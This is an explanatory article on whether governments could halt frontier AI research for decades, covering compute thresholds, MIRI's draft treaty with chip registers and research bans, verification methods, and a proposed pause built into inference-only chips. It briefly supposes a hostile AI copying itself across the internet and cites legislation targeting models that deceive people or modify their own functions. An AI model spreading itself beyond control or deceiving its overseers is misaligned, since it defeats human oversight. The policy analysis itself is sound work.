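# Suppressing AI research for decades: whether it could be done and what it would cost the rest of computing

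## What it would mean to stop AI research

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do work that once required human thought, such as translating text, writing programs or reading X-rays. Most of its recent progress has come from neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, build frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Some researchers and politicians fear that these companies will build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work, and that nobody will be able to control it.

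In 2023 the signatories of an open letter asked all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The laboratories did not pause. Senator Bernie Sanders's office later quoted the letter in the bill text in *AI Data Center Moratorium*, along with a call by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it.

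Six months is a short time, but the open-ended prohibition that Hinton and Bengio want might have to last for decades. Could governments hold AI development back that long, by open agreement or in secret, when there is a computer in nearly every office, car and pocket? A related question is whether people would have to live with fewer computers to stop a hostile AI system that already existed from copying itself from machine to machine until it dominated the internet. Both answers depend on which computers would have to be restricted. A data centre with 100,000 specialised chips can produce a frontier model in a reasonable time, but a home laptop can't. A halt limited to data centres would affect most people little, while one that extended to laptops would change how everyone lives.

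### Chips, algorithms, data and people

Chips, algorithms and data all go into a more capable model. An AI chip is a processor that does a great many multiplications at the same time. Nvidia's H100 is so common that analysts measure stocks of chips in H100-equivalents. They measure computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Algorithms are the methods a computer uses to adjust a model's parameters. A researcher who finds a better method can reach the same capability with less computation, which the field calls algorithmic progress. Data are the text, code and images a model trains on, along with exercises whose answers a computer can check.

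People choose the methods, run the experiments and fix what fails, now with help from AI models. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. This is Anthropic's own count, and progress may not have grown as much as the code. Still, the more of this work the models take over, the less a government gains by tracking researchers.

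Some of these inputs are much easier to find than others. A large AI data center can draw as much electricity as a town, and its owner has to buy the chips from someone. A better algorithm fits in a few pages, and nobody can take it back once it is out. Plans for a halt therefore tend to start with the chips.

AI chips do two jobs, training and inference. Training is the computation that produces or improves a model. In pretraining, the stage that uses the most computation, the computer runs a piece of text through the network, compares the network's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the prediction, and repeats the process with more text. Inference is running the finished model to get answers or actions from it. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each word or piece of a word, and inference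 about two. The computation per word therefore differs only by a factor of three. The amount of text differs far more, since a long answer has a few thousand words and a pretraining run processes trillions.

A trained model is a file. Its developer can keep the file secret or publish it as open weights, which anyone with enough hardware can run and alter. A halt on training would therefore not stop people from using today's AI or affect models already in circulation. A system that spread across the internet from machine to machine would need only computers good enough for inference (running the model), which takes far less hardware than training, although the largest models still need several AI chips just to hold their parameters in memory.

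### The arithmetic of a training run

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second at the low numerical precision that AI work uses. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another, so a realistic figure is 40% of the maximum:

10¹⁵ × 3.15 × 10⁷ × 0.4 ≈ 1.3 × 10²² FLOP per chip per year.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computation behind AI models, estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, its leading model of 2025. About 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips could do that much computation in a year, or 160,000 in three months.

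Lawmakers can turn such numbers into a compute threshold, a legal limit on the FLOP in a training run or on the number of chips in one place. S. 2938, a bill before the US Senate, defines an "advanced" system as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Congress Docket, an unofficial site that summarises bills. Reaching that total would take about 8,000 H100s running for a year. A university with 100 of them would need 80 years, and a hospital, a bank or a household would stay far below the threshold.

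A threshold limits computation, but the computation needed for a given capability shrinks as methods improve. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods halve it every year. After ten years it has fallen about a thousandfold, and a model as good as Grok 4 takes some 40 chips for a year instead of 40,000. Slower progress would only delay the problem, and faster chips would bring it forward. For a limit to last for decades, it would have to keep falling, which would bring ever smaller computers under it, or somebody would have to stop the research that finds better methods.

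### Three kinds of halt

"Stopping AI" can mean quite different things, and the cost to the rest of computing depends heavily on which one people mean.

The narrowest way to stop AI research is to halt only the largest training runs. Researchers carry on with small experiments, and companies go on selling the models they have. Verification, or checking that the other parties comply, is comparatively easy because inspectors need to find only the big clusters, which are conspicuous. Anthropic is running a small voluntary version. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) describes how the company put off pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, while smaller-scale research went on. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, acknowledges that this research will make up part of the delay. That hardly matters over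 six weeks, but over twenty years it could matter more than anything else, because whoever restarted the large runs could use everything learned in the small experiments. This would shorten the breakout time, which is the time a party abandoning an agreement needs to reach the forbidden capability.

A halt on AI research would forbid experiments, or at least those that aim at more capable systems. It would have to govern people and ideas, because a useful experiment may need only a few chips. Much of the mathematics is also used in statistics, robotics and medical imaging, so inspectors would have to judge the purpose of the work, and the size of a building would tell them little about that.

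A halt on advanced computing would restrict hardware. The mildest form would stop only new construction. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214), which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on 25 March 2026, would forbid new AI data centres until Congress passes laws to protect the public from AI. Existing data centres could continue training models. A stricter halt would restrict the manufacture or sale of the chips themselves, which would also harm other uses, because the same chips run finished models and do scientific simulation. One plan tries to limit that damage by having manufacturers build chips that can run models but cannot train them.

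### Where governments and companies stood in December 2026

No major government had adopted any of these halts by December 2026, but the idea had entered ordinary politics. On 3 September, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. Sanders and Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, summarize their plan on one page in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The plan would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency has rules in place, and punish evasion of either measure with up to 20 years in prison. The pause would stop the largest training runs, but their summary does not make clear how much smaller research it would also stop.

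Sanders and Casar's definition of superintelligence shows how hard it is to ban a capability. The page of 3 September covers any system that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, which a prosecutor could arguably apply to models already on sale. By 23 September, when they unveiled the bill, they had narrowed this to an AI that exceeds people across most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity, as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reported. The bill also covers "precursor characteristics", or warning signs, such as the ability to deceive people or modify its own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). An inspector can count chips before a training run begins, but can test for deception only once a model exists. The bill partly addresses this by requiring companies to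 submit their plans before development starts.

The bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, as Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) noted. Democrats then won the November midterm elections. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* suggests that a law on AI development may be more likely in the new Congress, though President Trump can veto it and seems likely to. In September he told the UN General Assembly that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". In a Senate speech on 2 December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency", as Mint's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI A National Emergency On U.S. Senate Floor* (2026) reported. Some British lawmakers also want a ban, and the campaign group ControlAI is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans,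 according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

Trump's administration has nonetheless held back particular products. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that in the summer of 2026 Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of another. Those measures restricted access to finished models but did not restrict training or research. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported that month in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

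Four days earlier the United States had announced a continuing dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to a September 2026 Reuters report. The channel is much more limited than the inspections that Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, had urged the two presidents to agree on that week.

The companies want AI research to be slowed but not stopped. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay of 30 November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes careful developers can build AI safely. Only the first reason bears on feasibility, and there he seems to assume that those states would not join a halt. He proposes a law that would slow the work by requiring companies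 to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, admit outside evaluators and meet safety thresholds before going further. Common Dreams reported that companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. The wait is meant to address recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems with little human involvement. Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI replied that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Charlie Bullock of LawAI pointed out that the one federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models.

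The judgement "infeasible" may reflect present tools more than a permanent limit. According to Scientific American, Anthropic itself floated a global mechanism in June to slow or even pause AI development, and said it could work only if the leading laboratories took part and could credibly show that they had slowed. In July Amodei and more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories signed a statement that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to set the pace deliberately. Nolan reported that they asked Washington to support an international effort to build those tools, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

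OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's essay. It argues for continuing to build smarter AI, with limits on how far it may exceed people and proof of adequate safeguards at each successive threshold. Altman and Brockman would measure progress chiefly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. They also said that OpenAI's own pause in September, when it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The pause applied only to OpenAI, and its rivals were free to continue.

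The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 through a verified slowdown between the United States and China, and holds that people can slow its arrival but cannot prevent it, according to Axios' *First look*. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the proposal's six authors, concedes that the audience is probably not going to listen. The fourteen-year delay would fall short of a halt "for decades", which implies at least twenty years. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) calls for an immediate prohibition. Other critics hold that suppressing AI for decades would require a surveillance state. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, 2025), a draft treaty, makes the most explicit claim that a halt could work. Scher considers the treaty technically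 sufficient if governments adopted it now, but says that the political will does not yet exist and that advances in AI could make the treaty less effective.

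## A draft treaty that caps training and bans some research

Scher wrote the treaty with David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta, his colleagues on the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. They released it in November 2025, two months after MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone.

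The treaty combines all three kinds of halt. It would ban large training runs, ban research that leads to more capable general-purpose AI, and put AI chips under international inspection, with the option of capping chip production. People could keep using existing models.

### The coalition and its limits on training

The United States and China would found the coalition, and other countries would join later. Both founders are needed because they do most frontier development. Scher and his colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both stopped but other countries continued, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The main incentive for other countries to join is access to AI chips, which members could buy from one another but outsiders mostly could not.

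An Executive Council, at first just the two founders, would decide by consensus, so either could veto any measure. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, monitor training runs and classify research. Its director-general could change a limit immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

The draft treaty would limit training by compute, since nobody can reliably predict a new model's abilities. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a hundredth of the threshold in the Senate bill S. 2938 and about one five-hundredth of what Grok 4 used. Even DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weights model close to the frontier when released, used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

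A lower cap of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training, the further training a model gets after pretraining, and to any new training of a model older than the treaty. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had published the weights of many of them. Governments can't take those weights back, but they could limit how much people improve the models.

Developers who wanted to use more than 10²² FLOP, but less than the banned amounts, would need permission and would have to show officials the training code and data. The code could use only techniques on an approved list. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would each have to approve the run in writing. Officials could stop the run if the model began to show worrying abilities. Below 10²² FLOP, anyone could train a model without telling anybody.

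| Limit | What happens above it | Time for 16 H100s to reach it | Time for 100 H100s to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Reporting, approval and monitoring | 1 week | 28 hours |
| 10²³ FLOP | Ban on post-training | 10 weeks | 12 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban on all training | 2 years | 4 months |

These times are based on the treaty commentary's assumption that the chips use 8-bit arithmetic and are busy half the time. An H100 then does about 10¹⁵ useful FLOP a second, 2.5 times what it would do at 16-bit precision while running at 40% of its maximum speed. The Technical Body could grant exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving cars and medical technology, even above 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and his colleagues call all their numbers guesses that need more study.

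### Counting the chips and watching them work

Limits on FLOP would be hard to enforce without knowing where the chips are. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each government would have to find every cluster on its territory with a capacity above 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. It would register each cluster's location, the type and quantity of its chips, and their serial numbers where available, and update the register at least every 90 days. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice and get the Technical Body's approval before moving or selling chips. Broken chips would count as working until officials had certified their destruction.

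One critic suggested raising the limit from 16 H100s to about 64, pointing out that 16 would need centuries to repeat the largest training runs of 2025, none of which had caused a catastrophe. On the treaty's own assumptions, 16 H100s would take roughly a thousand years to match Grok 4. But the treaty's ceiling on training is far below Grok 4, and 64 H100s would reach that ceiling in six months. Scher and his colleagues would rather set the limit too low than too high, since nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous and methods may improve before a treaty takes effect. They even consider cutting it to 8. But small clusters are hard to find. They expect intelligence agencies to locate data centres with 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about 1,000, and think anything below 100 may be quite difficult.

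Registered chips would then have to be kept where inspectors can reach them. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger data centre and use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now. Gathering the chips together would also make them easier to disable if a country breaks the rules.

The Technical Body would track each AI chip from fabrication to installation, and any plant it could not monitor would have to stop making them. This looks practical because few companies are involved. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine the most advanced factories need. However, China is developing its own supply chain, and Taiwan's disputed status would make it hard for Taiwan to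 sign. Taiwan already accepts international inspection of its nuclear plants without being a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Scher and his colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips. The council could also cap yearly production of AI chips, so that no country could stockpile them and then leave the treaty.

The treaty also covers chips used in ordinary electronics. Members could trade non-AI chips freely among themselves, but they would need authorisation to sell advanced ones to a country outside the coalition. "Advanced" means made with a 28-nanometre process or finer, which includes the processors in nearly all recent phones and laptops. Scher and his colleagues expect the monitoring of factories to have small side effects, because AI chips are easy to tell from phone chips. That may well be true inside the coalition, but countries outside it could find it harder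 to get computers of any kind.

The last check is on how registered chips are used. Inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, make owners declare each job, and rerun some jobs to check the declarations. With the methods of 2025, training needs much more traffic between chips than inference does, so inspectors could require slow cables that let a data centre run existing models but not train large new ones. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Military and intelligence data centres would get less intrusive inspections, although a rival would particularly fear cheating there.

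### Why the treaty also restricts research

Better methods would weaken the treaty's limits, as they would any compute threshold. Scher and his colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, so limits that kept pace would eventually cover household computers. They doubt that inspectors could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try. By slowing those improvements, the research ban would keep the treaty from having to cover people's laptops.

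They also worry about sudden drops in the computation needed. The transformer, the network design behind most current language models, cut it about sevenfold, equal to around two years of ordinary progress. A steady decline would give officials time to adjust the limits, but a sudden drop might not. Someone might also find a way to build powerful AI without today's neural networks and with far fewer chips, and counting chips would then do little to prevent it.

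The treaty would restrict four kinds of work:

- training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to develop;
- methods for training advanced AI outside monitored sites, or for evading the limits on FLOP;
- better ways of manufacturing AI chips;
- more powerful or more efficient AI chip designs.

The Technical Body would decide which projects are banned and which are "controlled", meaning that scientists could continue them under monitoring. Nobody in a member country could fund, host, teach or publish banned research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general abilities toward superintelligence.

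An earlier version, MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, covered more research, including all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, and training methods designed for consumer hardware. The November text covers only work that would "materially advance" toward superintelligence or undermine verification. This allows a lot of harmless research, but officials would have to judge in each case whether an idea brings superintelligence materially closer, and nobody has a good way to measure that.

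### How inspectors might check the research ban

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how to enforce restrictions but leaves open which research to prohibit. It describes 28 ways to check compliance or make violations less likely, in four groups: detecting secret projects, monitoring organisations that declare themselves, checking what registered chips do, and keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading.

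The main difficulty is that useful experiments need little equipment. Barnett studied the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open-weights models, and found that researchers had developed around half of them with less than 8 H100-equivalents. Under the treaty, a laboratory could own twice that much without registering anything. Scher knows of no method that would reliably find all clusters of that size.

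An idea that works in a small experiment often fails in a large one, though, so a researcher has to test it on many more chips. The biggest clusters would all be under inspection, so Scher thinks it especially valuable for inspectors or their software to read the code of training runs on registered chips and look for unfamiliar methods. Someone who found a better method on eight hidden chips could not then use it on 10,000 registered ones without revealing it to the inspectors.

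To find hidden projects, Scher relies mainly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests rewarding people who report illegal AI projects in the same way, and offering them and their families asylum. Few people can do this work, which makes monitoring easier. Scher and his colleagues had estimated that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Including everyone else with relevant skills, inspectors would probably need to keep track of tens of thousands of people. They could interview them and follow where they work.

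Most researchers would presumably obey the law. Scher guesses that if frontier research became a crime, the effort going into it would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, though he stresses that this is speculative. If progress slowed in the same proportion, which is also a guess, ten years under the ban would bring about as much progress as five weeks to one year does now. The limits on training would then need only modest cuts each decade. So an imperfect research ban might be good enough, provided it cut the effort by at least 90%.

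The checks would affect AI companies most. OpenAI and Anthropic could keep selling their existing models, but Scher's options include resident auditors, monitoring software on employees' devices, and an AI system that reads all the companies' code. To protect trade secrets, that system would report only suspected violations. Scher also lists polygraphs, though he acknowledges that scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening. Some measures, such as whistleblower rewards, could start quickly, but others, especially checks on chip use, still need a great deal of engineering.

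These estimates assume that people do the research. Once AI models can do it, a secret project needs only some chips and a copy of a capable model, and there may be no scientist who could be interviewed or become an informant. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. Inspectors would then have to monitor inference as well as training. One option is to build chips that run only approved models. The nearest precedent is copy protection on films and music, which, as Scher notes, has a poor record.

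He ends up unsure how easy verification would be. He thinks the worst problem is a data centre that the inspectors don't know about.

### What happens when a country cheats or leaves

A country that suspects another of cheating would first ask for an explanation. The other government would have to acknowledge the request within 36 hours and answer within five days. If the answer did not satisfy the first country, it could ask for a challenge inspection, which is a visit to a suspected site at 24 hours' notice. Each member would have to accept up to 20 of these inspections a year.

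But the council has to approve every challenge inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could apparently each block inspections of their own sites. In the earlier MIRI draft from the book's website, a majority of a 15-member council would have decided. The newer rule may make the treaty easier for the two powers to accept, but it leaves them to rely on their own intelligence agencies to check on each other.

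Proven violations would lead to tighter monitoring, the surrender of chips or trade sanctions. If these failed, members could seize chips, sabotage a project by cyberattack or, as a last resort, bomb a data centre. They would have to say publicly what they were attacking and stop once the threat was gone. Other members would promise not to treat a measured strike as an act of aggression. Members could also carry out such attacks against countries that had never signed.

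A member could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but would first have to hand over or disable its registered clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. Scher and his colleagues admit that such rules have failed before. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. A small country might give up its chips if the United States and China both insisted. But it is hard to see who could make either of those two do so, and their departure would do the most damage.

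### A university, a hospital and a small firm

Sixteen H100-equivalents is about the size of the cluster at a well-funded university laboratory, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty. Such a laboratory could keep its chips and would need no permission to train a model with less than 10²² FLOP. A university with 100 H100s would have to register them and either accept inspectors or move the chips to a monitored data centre, even if it used them only to simulate the climate, because the treaty's limits depend on what chips can do. If the university used the whole cluster to train one model for much more than a day, it would need approval from both inspectors.

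Its computer scientists would face restrictions regardless of how many chips they had. A professor looking for cheaper ways to train general-purpose models might have to stop, and teaching or publishing the results could be illegal, depending on how officials defined the banned research. The restrictions would not affect a colleague who trained a small model to find tumours.

A hospital with one eight-chip server for reading X-rays would not have to register it, and could develop its own diagnostic tools. If it used more than 10²² FLOP (two weeks of work for that server) to adapt a large model to its own records, it would have to let officials examine the training data, including patients' records. The officials would be supervised, with a log of who saw what and safeguards against copying. A medical exemption might make approval easier.

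A small firm that rents computing from a cloud company would leave most of the paperwork to its supplier. If it instead had three eight-chip H100 servers in its own building, it would be over the limit and would need permission even to sell one of them. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so the firm would need roughly 50 to 160 consumer PCs to reach the limit.

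Read literally, the draft treaty counts chips in the same building together, and it treats graphics processors as AI chips whether or not anybody uses them for AI. An animation studio with 200 powerful workstations might therefore have to register them. Scher and his colleagues did not intend to catch hobbyists or ordinary consumers, and they leave the definition of an AI chip to an annex they have not written. The treaty's effect on the rest of computing depends a good deal on that annex.

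### How long it could last, and how it would end

The treaty has no expiry date. MIRI's *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, aims to prevent superintelligence "for decades", which "essentially amounts to stopping AI research and development entirely". Scher and his colleagues are more moderate. They want governments to be ready for a halt of decades in case alignment, making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, turns out to be as hard as they fear. They concede that even a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, and they would let leaders end the halt early. Their research ban would also allow a great deal of specialised AI.

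The treaty's hardware controls might hold for quite a while against countries without an advanced chip industry, since MIRI expects that even a technologically advanced country would need more than ten years to reproduce the AI chip supply chain. But the treaty lets the United States and China keep their data centres, so either could switch from running models to training them soon after deciding to cheat. Scher and his colleagues think a return to training might take a decade or more if governments dismantled the chips and factories instead, but they accept the shorter time so that people can go on using AI.

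Their November 2025 claim that the treaty would be technically sufficient relied on two conditions: training a dangerous model still took a lot of computation, and existing models could not yet do much to advance AI research by themselves. They had already seen signs that the first condition might be changing, because newer models gain ability by doing more computation at inference. The second looked weaker by June 2026, when Anthropic reported its eightfold rise in code per engineer. A government that adopted the same text now would get less protection from it.

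They also admit that the United States would give up its lead. Since the political will for the whole treaty is lacking, they suggest reaching it in stages, starting with a joint American and Chinese declaration, limited information sharing and secure lines of communication. The dialogue and incident channel that the two governments announced in September 2026 resemble some of these early steps. Chip registers and foreign inspectors come much later in the plan.

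Some people who share MIRI's fears would use the same powers for a "controlled takeoff", in which governments supervise AI development and let it proceed slowly, so that researchers can use the strongest models they can still control to work on safety. They complain that MIRI has no plan for ending the ban. They also argue that a long ban would slow the safety research needed to end it, since researchers would have only old models to study and to use as assistants.

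Defenders of the treaty answer that the council can loosen the rules when the evidence justifies it, and that officials will know more by then than anyone does now. Scher and his colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the ban: years of demonstrated success in alignment research, expert consensus about what works, strong controls on misuse, and a single development project under global monitoring. Safety researchers who needed more computation could ask for an exception. Critics reply that once the council starts approving stronger models, the world is in a controlled takeoff. The two camps then differ mainly on how much proof of safety to demand before development resumes.

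The critics have a point that the treaty lacks a plan. It does not require anyone to do alignment research or pay for it, and the paper gives only a few lines near its end to the stage in which the world is supposed to solve the problem. The treaty could provide extra time without anyone making much use of it.

Supporters of a controlled takeoff also doubt that the halt would last thirty years. Governments change, and a country might pull out at the worst moment. Some of these supporters have run war games in which such agreements often collapsed. A controlled takeoff could collapse too, but if it succeeded it would have to hold for fewer years.

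## A ten-year pause built into the chips

MIRI's draft treaty would leave the United States and China with data centres full of chips that either country could turn back to training. In early October 2026 more than two dozen researchers at Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a working paper on how to replace those chips. Under their "hardwired pause", factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and switch to chips that can only run existing ones. The pause would cover the largest training runs and the hardware they need. In their public explanations, the researchers have not asked for a research ban like the treaty's.

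Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher and co-author, told the science magazine Nautilus that the plan is a template for a temporary stop of maybe ten years. At least one co-author, Krueger, who teaches AI at the University of Montreal, wants an indefinite international moratorium (Krueger 2026, *The midterms weren’t really about data centers*). Krueger thinks that a moratorium on new data centres isn't enough and that governments have to target the chips.

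### What training needs and inference doesn't

Training and inference both begin with the chip running text through the network. Inference ends there, but training then works backwards through the network to calculate gradients, which measure how a small change to each parameter would have affected the error. This backward pass accounts for roughly four of training's six FLOP per parameter, and the chip has to keep its intermediate results until it is over. The chips in a cluster also have to add their gradients together, and each chip then writes new values into its parameters. During inference, a chip reads the parameters repeatedly but never changes them.

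Inference is slow for a different reason. A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the chip has to fetch the parameters again for each one, so memory speed matters more than arithmetic, as AI Central's *Cerebras* explains. Chip companies have started to build separate hardware for inference. Nvidia paid $20 billion for the inference unit of the chip designer Groq in December 2025, and AMD partnered with the chipmaker Cerebras the following July, according to AI Central's *Tools For The Job*. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) argues that using the same hardware for both jobs is unnecessary and wastes money.

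But a chip that is good at inference may still be able to train, as Cerebras's can. The new partnerships also still use a conventional AI chip to read the user's prompt, a stage that involves the same heavy parallel arithmetic as training. Inference and the backward pass both consist mostly of multiplications, so a designer can't remove the circuits for one and keep the other. The designer could instead limit the memory for intermediate results or the links between chips, which would make training very slow. The most thorough method is to make the parameters impossible to change.

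### A chip that holds one model

The Toronto company Taalas has built such a chip, the HC1. It contains Llama 3.1 8B, a model whose 8 billion parameters Meta had published. Taalas sets the parameters in the pattern of the chip's transistors, so changing one would mean making a new chip. A single transistor both stores four bits and does the multiplication. AI Central's *Hardwired* reports that ordinary AI chips use around 90% of their energy to move data, which this design largely avoids. Taalas claims 17,000 tokens a second for one user, 74 times the speed of Nvidia's H200, on a card that draws about 200 watts. No independent test had confirmed this when AI Central wrote about it.

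Frontier models are much larger. At the HC1's density, a model with a trillion parameters would fill 125 chips and draw about 25 kilowatts. Spreading a model over many chips is already common. Google's Gemma 4 31B needs at least 64 of Groq's chips, according to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on inference chips. The paper's own designs, which nobody has manufactured, keep the parameters in rewritable memory, so an owner could load any model that fits. Chips like these would need a lock that accepts only approved models.

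Even the HC1 allows some changes to its model. ETN's *Raudalle poltettu LLM on äärimmäisen nopea* says that nobody can correct or fine-tune a burned-in model without a new chip. Yet AI Central reports that the HC1 has a small rewritable memory for adapters, sets of extra parameters that adjust a model's behaviour. Training adapters requires other hardware, but only a tiny fraction of the computation of pretraining. To run only the approved model, a chip would have to exclude adapters or accept only those that officials had signed.

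### Replacing the old chips

Until the new chips arrived, governments would register the old ones and check that nobody was training AI with them. Fithian, a Berkeley statistician and another co-author, told Nautilus that registration is feasible because AI chips are expensive and leave long paper trails. An American company that buys $10 million worth of computers reports the purchase to the tax authorities, since otherwise it would lose a large deduction. Krueger says governments could locate and control more than 99.9% of existing chips.

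Fithian concedes that the methods for checking what the chips are doing are less mature, but he argues that they don't have to be very sensitive because a serious violation would be enormous. OpenAI probably used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, its leading model. If these had been H100s, the run would have taken about 4 to 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and OpenAI's newer chips probably did more. A company or government would find it hard to disguise training on that many chips as something else. Fithian adds that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI.

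As production of inference-only chips grew, governments would phase out the old chips. In an article that Mint published in English, Holliday, Fithian and the Berkeley economist Barry Eichengreen suggest internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could still use training-capable chips for declared and transparent work.

The plan depends on the concentrated chip supply chain. Chip factories print circuits on silicon with light, using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light for the finest ones. Glass absorbs EUV light, so the machines focus it with mirrors. ASML makes all the EUV machines, and the German company Zeiss makes the mirrors. A single machine travels on 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, the Spanish version of their article. They also cite refined rare earths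 and high-purity quartz, which come from only a few places.

Later stages are nearly as concentrated. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor in most AI chips, and TSMC does most of the advanced packaging that joins the two. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that governments could halt production if they had to, and that a secret factory could not make frontier AI chips today. The HC1 needs neither high-bandwidth memory nor advanced packaging. If governments allowed only chips of that type, inspectors could treat a large order for either as a warning sign.

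China is the country most likely to build its own supply chain. Fithian says China can make the second-best type of lithography machine but still needs foreign components. *The Closing Window* (2026) says there may be a new way to make AI chips without huge factories, though it calls this speculative. It also finds that governments can track new chips much more easily than chips already sold.

The plan would leave the factories running, which limits how much it can lengthen the breakout time. A country that left the pause openly could not start training at once if its old chips were gone, but a factory that makes advanced inference chips could presumably go back to the old designs. The country would need several months to make the chips and several more to train a model. Other governments would see this and could respond, but the delay might be closer to one year than ten. Taiwan and South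 Korea could lengthen it by refusing to supply processors and memory. *AI Breakout Time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes designing a pause around this delay, as negotiators did in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The post argues that the deal's design was largely sound and that political pressures caused its collapse.

### Why rivals might keep to the pause

One objection is that the United States and China would each be tempted to cheat. Eichengreen and his co-authors reply that the two countries would be playing a repeated game, deciding again and again whether to cooperate. A government that cheats may gain now but lose more later, when the other side finds out and the pause collapses.

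A textbook version shows what this depends on. Let R be what a country gets each year if both pause, P what it gets if both race, and T what it gets if it cheats while the other pauses. Let p be the chance each year that the other side discovers the cheating, and δ the value a government places on next year relative to this year. If discovery ends the pause for good, cheating doesn't pay as long as

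δ × p × (R − P) ≥ (1 − δ) × (T − R).

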